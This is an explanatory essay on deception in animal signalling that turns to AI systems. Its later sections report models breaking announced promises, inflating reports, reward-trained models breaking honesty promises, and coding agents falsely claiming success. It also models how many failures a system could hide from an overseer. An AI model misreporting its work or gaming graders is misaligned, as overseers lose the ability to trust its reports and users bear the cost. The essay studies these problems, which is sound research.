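An animal that flees from a false alarm loses only a little time and food. Suppose this loss is 1 unit, and fleeing from a real predator saves it 100. It should flee if at least about 1% of alarms are true, so it still benefits on average from responding when there are 99 false alarms for each true one.

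A male firefly that answers the wrong flash loses his life. If dying costs him nine times what a mating gains him, he should approach only when more than 90% of flashes come from mates. In the earlier firefly example, a quarter of flashes came from predators, so a male with these stakes would do better to stay away. (The example assumed that approaching was still his best choice, which is true only if dying costs him less than three matings.)

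### Mimics do best while they are rare

Suppose a flock hears ten true alarms a month, and fleeing at every alarm is worthwhile as long as there are no more than five false alarms for each true one. Some birds start giving false alarms to steal food, five times a month each. With nine such cheats, there are 45 false alarms a month, and listeners still flee at all of them. With eleven, there are 55, and listeners do better to ignore alarms. Once they do, false alarms stop working for every cheat, including the first, and true alarms no longer make the flock flee.

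Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection because a strategy's success depends on how common it is. The number of cheats stays near a balance point, here about ten, or swings around it, as with the liars in the hybrid equilibrium.

This assumes that listeners treat all alarms alike. If they can sort alarms by caller, place or sound, they can apply the rule to each kind separately, and a cheat who uses one kind makes only that kind less reliable.

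### False alarms over food

Fork-tailed drongos, African birds that mimic other species, seem to exploit this sorting. They use false alarms to scare other animals away from food, then steal it. Researchers followed 64 drongos for nearly 850 hours and saw almost 700 attempted thefts, as Graber reports for Scientific American. Stolen food made up nearly a quarter of the birds' daily intake. National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk* reports that in an earlier study, about half of all thefts involved a false alarm.

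Flower, Gribble and Ridley found in *Deception by flexible alarm mimicry in an African bird* that target species respond less when a drongo repeats the same false alarm, but keep responding when it changes the call. A single drongo may know the alarms of up to 32 species, so it can switch between many false alarms.

A bird fooled by a drongo's false alarm also usually loses little, because drongos gave false alarms most often for small, low-value food items, according to the University of Cape Town. Drongos warn of real predators too. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* describes pied babblers as better defended because they respond to drongos, although they have to put up with the false alarms. Baigrie, Thompson and Flower (2014) found that other species forage more and watch for danger less when they hear a drongo's ordinary calls.

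These findings are in the direction the rule predicts, but a stricter test needs the ratio of true to false alarms. *Monkeys crying wolf?* (Wheeler 2009) provides a rough ratio for wild tufted capuchin monkeys in Argentina. Wheeler hung platforms of banana pieces in the trees and recorded the urgent "hiccup" calls that capuchins also give when they see cats and snakes. Over 499 observation periods, the observed monkeys gave 25 apparently deceptive alarms and only 4 in response to possible threats. Another 31 followed aggression or other monkeys' alarms. Low-ranking monkeys, which can't take food by force, gave 24 of the 25 apparently deceptive alarms. Ten of the 25 made at least one neighbor flee, and in seven of those cases the caller probably got more food as a result.

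At 25 false alarms to 4 true ones, fleeing is worthwhile if ignoring a true alarm costs more than 6.25 times as much as fleeing from a false one. With death on one side and some banana on the other, the rule seems to favor fleeing every time. The monkeys did nothing of the kind. In Wheeler (2010), *Decrease in alarm call response among tufted capuchins in competitive feeding contexts*, the reactions of individual monkeys to urgent alarms with no visible cause were as follows:

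| Reaction | 44 calls away from contested food | 105 calls at the platforms |
|---|---|---|
| **Fled** | 27.3% | 7.6% |
| **Only looked around** | 25.0% | 21.9% |
| **Did nothing** | 47.7% | 70.5% |

One reason for the mismatch is that a monkey can look around instead of fleeing or ignoring the call. Looking takes almost no effort and doesn't give up the food, so it is worthwhile at a much lower probability of danger than running. If looking is usually enough to find a predator in time, running adds little. This explains why contested food made fleeing much rarer but barely changed how often monkeys only looked. It doesn't explain why 70.5% of calls at the platforms got no reaction at all.

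Distance from the caller may explain part of that. Monkeys far from the food fled after only 2 of 54 calls, compared with 2 of 30 for monkeys on a platform and 4 of 17 for monkeys right beside one. Wheeler had expected those far from the food to flee most readily, since they had the least to lose. Capuchins at the site tend to notice ground predators only at very short range, so an alarm from far away may be true even though the predator poses no danger to the listener. In that case, G in the rule is small for that listener. But Wheeler didn't record how far each listener was from the caller, and four escapes in 17 calls is little evidence to base an explanation on.

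Capuchins don't appear to tell false alarms from real ones by sound. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, found little or no acoustic difference between false alarms and calls given at model predators. When they played recordings where no food was at stake, monkeys reacted to 11 of 12 false alarms and 10 of 12 real ones. The callers' identity probably doesn't explain the skepticism either, because most of those false alarms came from low-ranking monkeys. Context is the remaining explanation. Capuchins may trust alarms less around contested food, or they may be too busy competing to respond to any signal.

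Not every species shows this pattern. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* reports that monkeys gave more deceptive alarms when competition for food was high, but also responded to alarms most often then. However, the researchers filmed the calls at the feeding site and observed the other calls in the field, where they were more likely to miss some.

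### Bluffing before a fight

Threats are a harder case because both parties want something only one can have. In a standard example of bluffing, a mantis shrimp that has just molted is too soft to fight but may still threaten a rival. If shrimp never backed down from threats, they would sometimes attack a rival that could injure them.

Magnus Enquist modeled such contests in 1985. Two animals, each weak or strong, want the same resource. Each knows its own strength and shows signal A or signal B. Neither signal takes effort to produce. Each animal then attacks, flees, or waits and attacks only if the other stays. When signaling is honest, strong animals show A and weak ones show B. Weak animals flee from A, and two animals that show the same signal fight. A bluffer is a weak animal that shows A, which scares off other weak animals, and tries to flee if its opponent also shows A.

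A worked example shows how frequency dependence limits bluffing. Half the animals are strong, and the resource is worth 10. A fight between two weak animals reduces each one's payoff by 4, so each averages 1. A bluffer loses 6 when a strong animal attacks it, and two bluffers who meet average 1 each, as if they had fought.

| Share of weak animals that bluff | Bluffer's average payoff | Honest weak animal's average payoff |
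|---|---|---|
| **Almost none** | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| **37.5%** | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| **Almost all** | −2.5 | 0 |

Bluffing spreads while it is rare, but stops spreading at 37.5% because bluffers increasingly meet each other. If an attack by a strong animal did more than 9 units of harm, bluffing wouldn't be an advantage even when rare, and the signals would stay honest.

Researchers disagree about whether evolution reaches such mixtures. Simulations by Szalai and Számadó in 2009 produced several mixtures of honest and cheating types. Helgesen and co-authors found none in 2013 and attributed the earlier result to the study's short list of strategies and its payoffs. *When honesty and cheating pay off* (Számadó, 2017) reran the simulations with all 36 distinct behaviors available, varying the payoffs, the starting population and the costs of fighting.

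Both honest signaling and bluffing still evolved, but how often they did depended heavily on the starting population. Most runs that started with a random mixture of all 36 behaviors ended without informative signals. When runs started with only the eight behaviors from the 2009 study, though mutation could still introduce the other 28, honest populations were among the most common outcomes and bluffing was more common too. The critics' payoffs made bluffing rarer but didn't eliminate it. With the critics' values for the fitness lost by fighting, however, signaling of either kind rarely evolved, whatever the other settings.

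Számadó defends the narrower start by arguing that real signals don't arise from random behavior and probably begin as cues that already reveal something, such as the first movement of an attack. That is plausible, but a population that starts with the eight behaviors already contains animals for which A means "strong". The simulations are therefore stronger evidence that bluffing can persist in a working signal system than of how such a system begins. They also don't show how common bluffing should be, because most of the settings came from regions where the 2009 study had already found signaling.

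Song sparrows may be a real example of such a mixture. Their quiet "soft song" takes almost no effort to produce and reliably predicts an attack, and rivals retaliate against it. Yet some less aggressive birds overuse threat signals, and some aggressive ones underuse them. Számadó suggests that frequency dependence maintains this variety, but nobody has shown that the payoffs change with frequency as the model requires.

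### The missing arms race

If false signals harm receivers, selection should favor receivers that detect them, then senders that lie better, and so on. According to Noble's *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, John Krebs and Richard Dawkins predicted in 1984 that conflicts of interest would lead to such an arms race between manipulative senders and skeptical receivers, with ever more costly signals. Brusse and Bruner ask why this arms race seems to be missing. Biologists have observed that senders change their signals easily while receivers' responses are hard to change, so receivers seem to have settled into the slower role.

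Receivers keep responding partly because the stakes are unequal. Dawkins and Krebs argued that prey evolve faster than predators because a predator that fails loses a meal, while a prey animal that fails loses its life. Similarly, a listener that is too trusting of false alarms loses a meal, but one that is too skeptical of alarms may be killed. Selection for skepticism is therefore weak and can easily go too far.

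Brusse and Bruner propose a different answer, based on games in which senders and receivers had the same interests. Signaling evolved more often in these games when receivers adapted more slowly than senders, at a half or a tenth of their speed. Real senders and receivers interact in many situations, some with conflict and some without. Potential mates, for example, may have conflicting interests in courtship and shared ones elsewhere. If receivers can't fine-tune their behavior to every situation, slow adaptation may disadvantage them somewhat in conflicts but help both sides develop useful signals where their interests coincide.

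Brusse and Bruner didn't simulate the mixture of situations this argument depends on, so they haven't shown that it holds. The argument also has a gap, because selection among individuals could favor fast adaptation even if every receiver would be better off in a population that adapts slowly. Slow adaptation benefits the whole population when a signaling system becomes established, while a single receiver that adapts faster than the rest can avoid being fooled right away.

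Individuals can also adapt within their lifetimes. In *Deception and the Evolution of Plasticity* (2014), Rory Smead models individuals that can learn how to signal and respond, in games with shared, opposed and partly shared interests. When interests are fully shared, evolution usually eliminates the learners. Learners do best when interests are partly shared, because they can learn when to deceive and when to trust. This suggests that partial conflict may produce more flexible animals instead of increasingly extreme signals. The result also seems to conflict with the idea that receivers gain by being slow to respond.

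### When future credibility outweighs one lie

A receiver that remembers past encounters can punish a lie by ignoring the liar afterwards. In *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, Silk, Kaldor and Boyd (2000) show that repeated encounters can keep low-cost signals honest even when the two sides' interests conflict and neither has any interest in coordinating. They also report that female rhesus macaques use honest calls of this kind to ease interactions in which their interests conflict.

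The condition is simple if one detected lie ends all trust. Let g be what a lie gains the sender now, and v the average value, per encounter, of being an honest sender whom the receiver believes. Let w be the probability that there will be another encounter after the present one, so that the expected number of further encounters is w/(1 − w). If the receiver detects a lie with probability q, honesty pays when

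g < q · v · w / (1 − w)

In the begging example with a free signal, a healthy child gains 0.25 by lying. A needy child gains 0.75 when its parent believes it, and children are needy 20% of the time, so credibility is worth an average of 0.15 per encounter. If parents detect every lie, a child should stay honest as long as it expects at least 1.67 further encounters, so w must be at least 0.625. If parents detect only one lie in five, the child must expect at least 8.3 further encounters, so w must be at least 0.89.

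In the last encounter, w is zero, so any gain makes lying worthwhile. If both parties know which encounter is last, lying can become worthwhile much earlier. Game theorists solve repeated games by working backward from the last encounter, as the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* recommends. Suppose both parties know there will be exactly 20 encounters. The receiver will ignore the signal in the 20th, so the sender has no credibility to protect in the 19th. The receiver will therefore ignore that signal too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier encounter. This doesn't happen if the parties never know which encounter is the last.

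If receivers never detect lies, q is zero and the condition again fails. This is a serious problem for begging, since a parent usually can't find out afterwards whether a chick was hungry. *Honesty through repeated interactions* (Rich and Zollman, 2015) offers a solution that doesn't require detecting lies. The parent tracks how often each chick begs and ignores those that beg too often. If chicks are needy 20% of the time and the parent tolerates begging 20% of the time, a chick that begs while healthy uses up a request it will need later. It gives up 0.75 to gain 0.25, so it does best to beg only when needy, even if begging itself barely harms it.

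The parent's limit can be less strict. With the running example's payoffs, any limit up to 50% can be part of an equilibrium, though at 50% the parent gains nothing by listening. These parents respond to every signal from a chick that stays within the limit, unlike parents at a hybrid equilibrium. The model doesn't determine which limit a population would settle on.

It also assumes that the parent knows how often a chick begs in the long run, which takes many encounters to learn. Over ten encounters, an honest chick that is needy 20% of the time has a 32% chance of being needy three or more times, and a strict parent would then wrongly ignore it. A more generous limit avoids this mistake but allows some lying.

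The evidence from nature is mixed. Several experiments on alarm calls found that rodents and primates respond less to individuals that call too often. But common cuckoo chicks get reed warblers to feed them by begging more frequently than the warblers' own chicks do. Most experiments on begging stay within the normal range, where the parent's limit would have no visible effect. Rich and Zollman point out that to test the theory, researchers would have to make a chick appear to beg too often and see whether its parents stop responding.

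Receivers can also leave a dishonest sender and deal with someone else. The sender then loses more by lying if the relationship brought other benefits. If those benefits were worth another 0.10 per encounter in the example, and every lie were detected, w would need to be only 0.5. But a sender that can immediately find another trusting partner loses nothing. Partner choice therefore works best where partners are hard to replace or where word of a lie spreads. It can also divide a community. In simulated social networks, selfish lies break the network into smaller and smaller pieces, while white lies can help hold it together.

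A sender that can take on a new identity escapes its record in the same way, but receivers can respond by distrusting newcomers. With the same payoffs, certain detection and w at 0.9, if receivers ignored every newcomer for its first two encounters, a liar that starts again would lose about 0.26, just more than the 0.25 it gained. Honest newcomers would also be ignored for those two encounters. Siberian jays seem to make a similar trade-off. Neighbors sometimes intrude on a territory and give false warnings to get at food. *Who do you trust?* (Cunha and Griesser, 2021) reports playback experiments in which breeding birds fled sooner and stayed away longer after warnings from former group members than after warnings from neighbors or strangers. An honest warning from a stranger therefore gets a weaker response too.

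## How language models report when their stated interests differ from the listener's

Researchers have begun to put AI systems in the sender's role in these games, using two methods that produce quite different senders. Most describe the payoffs to a language model in its prompt, the text it receives as input, and record its messages. A few instead train a simple learning program inside the game, so that payoffs shape its behavior as selection does in the evolutionary models.

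### The state plus the bias

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had eight language models play the biased sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. They told each model the state to six decimal places and its own payoff, which had a bias of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. The model then sent one short message. The prompt was either neutral, told the model to maximize its own payoff, or stressed accurate and honest communication. Each model saw the same 200 states under every combination of bias and prompt. Later additions to the design brought the total to 39,569 messages.

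A statistical decoder, rather than a second language model, played the receiver. It learned to estimate the state from the message using the recorded states and messages, so it stood in for a listener who has adjusted to that particular sender.

The table compares the messages with the most informative equilibrium at each bias. An information score of 1 means the message shows which twentieth of the range contains the state, and 0 means it reveals nothing. The observed scores exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

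| Bias | Signals at equilibrium | Predicted information | Observed information | Listener's typical error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| **0.01** | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| **0.04** | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| **0.08** | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| **0.12** | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.19 |

The messages carried less information as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but still far more than at equilibrium. The models typically reported the state plus their bias rather than a vague range, so a model with a bias of 0.12 that saw 0.50 would send "0.62". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A third of those reports came from the prompt that stressed honesty, so that prompt can't have done much to prevent the inflation. The choice of prompt also barely affected how much information the messages carried.

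A listener who knows that the sender inflates its report by 0.12 can subtract that from 0.62 and choose 0.50, so the sender gains nothing from the inflation. A listener who takes the report to be the true state chooses 0.62, which is the sender's ideal and 0.12 too high for the listener. Even so, at every positive bias in the table, the error from taking the report literally is smaller than the typical error at equilibrium, just as letting a biased expert decide can be better than listening to cheap talk.

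The lower scores at high bias suggest that some reports departed from the pattern or that the decoder misread them. But the sender's losses imply that, at a bias of 0.12, an adjusted listener would still typically be off by only about 0.04.

Whether these advisors are truthful is less clear. The benchmark measures honesty by how much information a report conveys, and a sender that always adds 0.12 conveys as much as one that states the exact truth. When the state is 0.50, that sender reports "0.62", which is false as a claim about the state but merely self-interested as advice about which act to choose. A number alone doesn't show which of the two is meant.

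Adding the bias once is also not an equilibrium strategy, because a sender whose listeners correct for it does better to exaggerate more. The models behaved like the laboratory subjects who exaggerate because they expect to be believed, without considering that listeners might correct for it. Each message was a separate one-shot game, with no feedback that could have led the models to exaggerate further.

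### Vagueness on request

Four of the eight models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. In a further test, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told all eight models how many intervals the equilibrium divides the range of states into. They counted how often a message named a correct interval containing the state. As a control, they gave the models a number of intervals two higher than the true one, for which no equilibrium exists. Each range of results below covers the four positive biases.

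| Model | Correct interval when told the right number | Correct interval when told the wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| **Kimi-K3** | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| **Four non-reasoning models** | 0% | 0% |

The reasoning models could therefore produce the strategic partition, but none adopted it without the hint. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes gave the true partition despite the wrong number, which suggests that it worked out the answer. GPT-5.5 mostly followed the wrong number, so in the main test it may have computed the partition or reproduced a standard formula for whatever number it received. That formula is very probably in the models' training data.

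The benchmark can't show that honesty kept the models from being vague, because vagueness would have increased their loss. Once a listener has adjusted to the sender's habits, the sender does better by revealing the exact state than by using the equilibrium partition. Consistent with this, the hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

The researchers nearly missed the difference between the two groups of models because of their decoder, which they had specified before collecting data. It read the first number in each message and converted it to a state on a single scale. That worked for bare numbers, but with the hint, some messages gave a range such as 0.51 to 0.74 and others contained "Interval 7", which the decoder read as the number 7. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval partition in 80% of its messages, yet the decoder found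 only two intervals and gave it an information score of 0.17. A corrected decoder that treats each kind of message separately gave 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. The researchers also added the count in the table above, which they made directly from the message text, without a fitted decoder.

### Senders trained inside the game

A reinforcement learner tries different actions and repeats those that earn high rewards, so its rewards determine what it learns to do. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two such learners play Crawford and Sobel's game, one as sender and the other as receiver. The learners reached equilibrium play, and the sender's messages carried less information when its interests differed more from the receiver's.

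In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) trained only the sender. The sender is a program that estimates the payoff of each message in each state, favors the messages with the highest estimates, and occasionally sends one at random. The receiver knows the sender's current strategy and always gives the best reply.

This setup is mathematically close to selection. Let μ(x, m) be the probability that the sender uses message m in state x, and u(x, m) the payoff from doing so. A simplified version of the learning equations, with the same resting points, is

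dμ(x, m)/dt = μ(x, m) · [v(x, m) − v̄(x)]

v(x, m) = u(x, m) − τ ln μ(x, m)

Here v̄(x) is the average of v over the messages used in state x. Without the term in τ, this is the replicator equation, with messages competing in each state instead of strategies in a population. The τ term gives rare messages a small advantage, so they never disappear completely. Mutation has a similar effect.

When sender and receiver had the same interests, senders that began with uninformative messages always learned to communicate. In simulations with 21 states, they achieved at least 98% of the possible benefit, but never all of it. Because any message might be a random experiment, the receiver chooses an act slightly closer to the middle than the message suggests. The sender learns to exaggerate to compensate, and several states near each end of the range come to share a message. So noise can cause exaggeration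 even without a conflict of interest.

With a biased sender, Calvano and colleagues proved that learning never settles at any equilibrium, provided that the bias is more than half the gap between neighboring states. In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest states shared messages while the lower ones went through an endless cycle:

1. The sender in each lower state starts to use the message of a state above it, and the receiver adjusts its reading of that message.
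2. The lowest state's old message falls out of use, except in random experiments.
3. The receiver learns nothing from that message, so it responds with an act near the middle of the range.
4. Senders in states near the middle find this response attractive and take over the message, and the climb continues.

Below the cutoff, the messages at any one moment still reveal almost all of the sender's information. Both parties do better on average than they would at the most informative equilibrium. Signals also stayed informative during the cycles in the random games of conflict.

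The two studies disagree about whether learning settles down, and their receivers learn differently. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver learns by trial and error, while Calvano and colleagues' adjusts at once. Calvano and colleagues got similar results with a receiver that learns faster than the sender, but they suspect that a slower one would make messages less informative. If so, the good outcome depends on a receiver that keeps up with every change in the sender's language.

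### Promises to other agents

Researchers have found much more dishonesty when language models announce what they intend to do. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games, such as one in which each player decides how much to put into a shared fund. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, and instructed it to maximize its own payout. On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

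The experimenters assigned the models every possible announcement in turn instead of letting them choose their own. A player that ignored its own announcement and responded only to those of the others would act against its announcement in half of the scenarios in the three games with two actions, and in five sixths of the scenarios in the three games with six actions. The average is two thirds, and GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7%. A high rate may therefore show only that an assigned announcement had no influence on the model's choice.

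The models broke their announcements less often when doing so would harm the group. They broke them 72.9% of the time when they could benefit without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense.

Shi and colleagues also had another model rate the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken announcements. Most showed little or no awareness that the player was going back on its word. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), three models wrote a private plan, made their own announcement and then acted, in repeated versions of six games. By contrast, most of their deviations were already in the private plan, and in the most deceptive conditions more than 90% were. The rate varied with the game, from 0% to 98.6% for the same model. The studies may disagree about awareness because their procedures differ. A model that plans before it speaks has an occasion to write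 down a deception, while one that receives a ready-made announcement may never consider it.

### Permission, reputation and punishment

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied 20 gpt-5-mini agents that competed for resources over up to 40 turns. Each agent could announce to its neighbors whether it would attack on the next turn, and whom. The share of announcements that didn't match what the agent then did was 44% when the prompt didn't mention lying and 65% when it explicitly permitted lying.

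Permission mainly increased mismatches in which an agent named one target and attacked another, which rose from 17% to 34% of announcements. Most of the other mismatches were threats that the agent didn't carry out. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of announcements.

The 44% probably overstates how often the agents lied. Agents announce what they will do next turn, and by then a neighbor may have gained or lost forces, so an agent can sincerely announce an attack and then have good reason to drop it. Without a private plan to compare with the announcement, like those in *When Agents Lie*, we can't tell a change of mind from a lie.

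In some runs, each agent could see how truthful its neighbors had been. This left the overall rate of mismatches about the same, but made attacks after a promise of peace even rarer. One possible explanation is that an agent wants its neighbors to believe its promises of peace, so that they don't arm against it, but cares little whether they believe its threats. Bhandary and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

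*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) let models make their own promises. Groups of five contributed to a shared fund for 20 rounds, and a promise counted as broken if the actual contribution differed substantially from it. Across all experiments, Qwen Plus broke 13.3% of its promises, about ten times the rate of any other model. When groups had only public messages and nobody could punish, it broke 33.5%.

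In other versions, an elected manager could fine players. The table shows how often three of the models broke promises when everyone saw the fines and the reasons for them, and when a fined player saw only that it had lost tokens.

| Model | Everyone sees fines | Fines are anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| **Grok 3** | 0.0% | 4.3% |

Visibility made no difference to Qwen Plus, which broke about 21% of its promises either way, or to DeepSeek V3, which broke none. Seyedin and colleagues ran each setup only five times and give no estimates of variance, so changes of two or three percentage points could be chance, but the larger gap between Qwen Plus and the other models probably isn't.

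Non-binding messages can also help models coordinate. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models negotiating in competitive conditions achieved 18.0% of the best joint result without messages and 63.2% with them. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) found that messages raised the payoffs of four small models in repeated two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player always gains by betraying the other. These gains aren't evidence of honesty, because part of the benefit may come from steadier behavior, whether or not the messages are true. Messages cut the rate at which the small models switched actions between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%.

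### Why the results differ

The prompt only describes the payoffs. If a listener corrects for a language model's inflated report, the model's payoff falls, but the model doesn't change, because its way of answering comes from earlier training that didn't include this game. For Calvano and colleagues' trained sender, the same loss changes which message it sends next. This is why the trained sender keeps escalating, while the language models add their bias once and stop.

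The payoffs were only described in both games, so that can't explain why language models reveal so much about facts and break so many promises. A more likely reason is that the games reward different things. In Crawford and Sobel's game, a sender can gain only by changing what the listener does, whereas a player in the shared-fund game gains by keeping its tokens whether or not anyone believed its promise. A model that follows the instruction to maximize its payout will therefore break its promise without needing to mislead anyone. Skyrms's definition of deception requires the sender to benefit through the receiver's response, so many of the broken announcements in Shi and colleagues' study would not qualify. Their 56.6% is therefore not comparable to a rate of false reports.

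Repetition should favor honesty if players remember lies and respond to them, but the repeated games gave very different results. Most of Seyedin and colleagues' models almost never broke a promise, while nearly half of the announcements in Bhandary and colleagues' game were false. The two studies used different models, rules and definitions, so we can't isolate the effect of repetition. Language models can react to the history in their prompts, but this has a weaker effect than selection. In *When Agents Lie*, some models treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk. The first group earned less from the opening round onward, and the gap didn't close in ten rounds, whereas selection would have made their strategy rarer.

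### The missing experiments

None of these researchers trained a language model on the payoffs of a reporting game while its listener adapted. The trained senders start with no language and no habit of accuracy to lose. The language models have both, but they aren't trained on their payoffs. So we don't know whether a model that begins by adding its bias once would learn to escalate, become vague or report the exact state.

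The experiments on factual reports also include no penalties for false statements and no chance of detection. Varying these would test what the hybrid equilibrium predicts about penalties for lying. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that they also haven't tested how their models would behave when vagueness is rewarded.

The senders in these games also report a number from a prompt or announce a future move. An AI system reporting to an overseer, by contrast, often has to describe its own past work, including mistakes the overseer would want to know about but may not be able to find.

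## Keeping an AI system's reports to its overseers honest

When an AI system finishes a task, its overseer often relies mainly on the system's own report to know what it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines such reports from coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on their own. In one case, a user asked an agent to fix a database with missing tables. The agent added code and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine meant to create the tables discarded all its instructions.

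A simple report on whether a task succeeded fits the signaling model like this:

| Part of the model | In a task report |
|---|---|
| **State** | The task succeeded or failed |
| **Signal** | A claim of success or an admission of failure |
| **Act** | The overseer accepts the work, or holds it back and checks it |
| **Sender's payoff** | The reward the system gets in training |
| **Receiver's payoff** | The value of good work, minus the harm from accepting failed work and the effort of checking |
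| **Selecting process** | Reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded reports more common |

The system's "interest" here means only what its training rewards. If training rewards false claims, the system will tend to make more of them, whether or not it has anything like a wish to deceive.

### Why some reports should be false

The argument for expecting false reports has four premises and a conclusion:

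1. Training favors reports that earn reward.
2. A false claim of success sometimes earns more than an admission of failure.
3. Overseers check only some reports.
4. The expected penalty for a false claim is smaller than the expected gain.
5. So we should expect a mixture of true and false reports.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. If training always rewarded false claims, the system would eventually report every failure as a success. A mixture of true and false claims is stable only if overseers trust claims less as false ones become more common, as parents do at the hybrid equilibrium in the begging game.

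Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer accepts a claim of success only if it is at least 90% likely to be true, and that the system always reports its successes. If 70% of 1,000 tasks succeed, the system makes 700 true claims. The overseer can tolerate one false claim for every nine true ones, or about 78. At the hybrid equilibrium, the system therefore reports about 78 of its 300 failures as successes, or about 26%.

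If 95% of tasks succeed and the system reports every failure as a success, a claim of success is 95% likely to be true. The overseer still accepts every claim, so every failure can stay hidden.

| Tasks that succeed | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Failures reported as successes | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 500 | 56 | 11% |
| **70%** | 300 | 78 | 26% |
| **85%** | 150 | 94 | 63% |
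| **90%** | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| **95%** | 50 | 50 | 100% |

As the success rate rises towards 90%, the number of hidden failures grows even though there are fewer failures to hide. As with begging, a heavier penalty at the hybrid equilibrium would make the overseer accept more claims but wouldn't make false claims rarer.

### How reward shapes reports

Good evidence supports the first premise. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents stating that graders reward either finishing the task or honesty. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. Copies of a version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time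 if the documents favored finishing the task and 9% if they favored honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model's honesty depend more on what it expected graders to reward.

Reward can also affect reports that it isn't meant to target. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only correct solutions. This kind of training reinforces or discourages each answer as a whole, so it discourages an admission of failure along with the wrong solution before it. The resulting pressure worked against admissions in all 517 groups of answers where it could be measured. In a small pilot, shielding admissions from this pressure raised their rate by 19 percentage points on average. Even so, the rate of admissions ended above its starting level in half of the 20 full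 training runs and below it in the other half.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested directly what happens when a false report earns more. They trained language models to judge whether a program is correct. The verdict "buggy" earned a reward r if the model also gave an input on which the program failed. The verdict "correct" earned b without any check, because passing tests can't prove that a program has no bugs. If the program is buggy, the false verdict earns b for certain. The honest verdict earns r only if the model's example works, which happens with probability p. Honesty therefore earns more on average when

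pr > b

The training method compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards, much as the replicator dynamics favor strategies with above-average payoffs. Across seven setups, including logic puzzles and school math, no run with pr above b ended in a collapse of honesty. Runs with pr well below b usually did. Some runs with pr just below b recovered because the model got better at finding valid examples before honest answers died out.

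Graders of real work can have the same flaw as this reward. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gave five language models transcripts of simulated customer service and asked whether the agent had completed its task. Confident closing language led the models to rate tasks as more complete, regardless of the outcome. A developer who used such a model as a grader would reward confident claims along with good work. The effect depends on the judge, though. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which a fixed persuasive answer unrelated to the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

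Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that OpenAI itself blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also offer an explanation in which no grader ever rewarded a false report. If training tasks are easy enough that models always do the work they report, then doing the work and claiming to have done it always occur together in training. Models could then make false reports when they later face longer or more tedious tasks and leave some of the work undone.

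### Checks and penalties

How often overseers check is harder to establish. Yang and colleagues point out that in "vibe coding", developers describe what they want and review little of the resulting code. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that users had reported and found that 10.3% involved an agent misdescribing its own actions. One user learned only later that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files. We can't tell from complaints how many misreports users never noticed.

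Developers can check far more than users do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that automated monitoring covers all external use in which the model operates tools. This weakens the third premise as a claim about what developers see, but monitoring for misconduct doesn't establish whether each piece of work is good.

The fourth premise has the least direct evidence, because developers seldom publish their reward schemes. Outcome-only training like that of Feng and colleagues gives no reward for a failed task, whether or not the model admits the failure. Falsely claiming success therefore does not lower the model's reward, and it raises the reward whenever a fallible grader believes the claim.

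After deployment, most of the harm from a false report falls on the person who receives it. Yang and colleagues found that when users challenged a false or unsupported claim, dealing with it took, on average, 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time. About 40% of user messages in these cases expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions. These consequences penalize the system only if the developer uses them in training.

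### How often systems misreport their work

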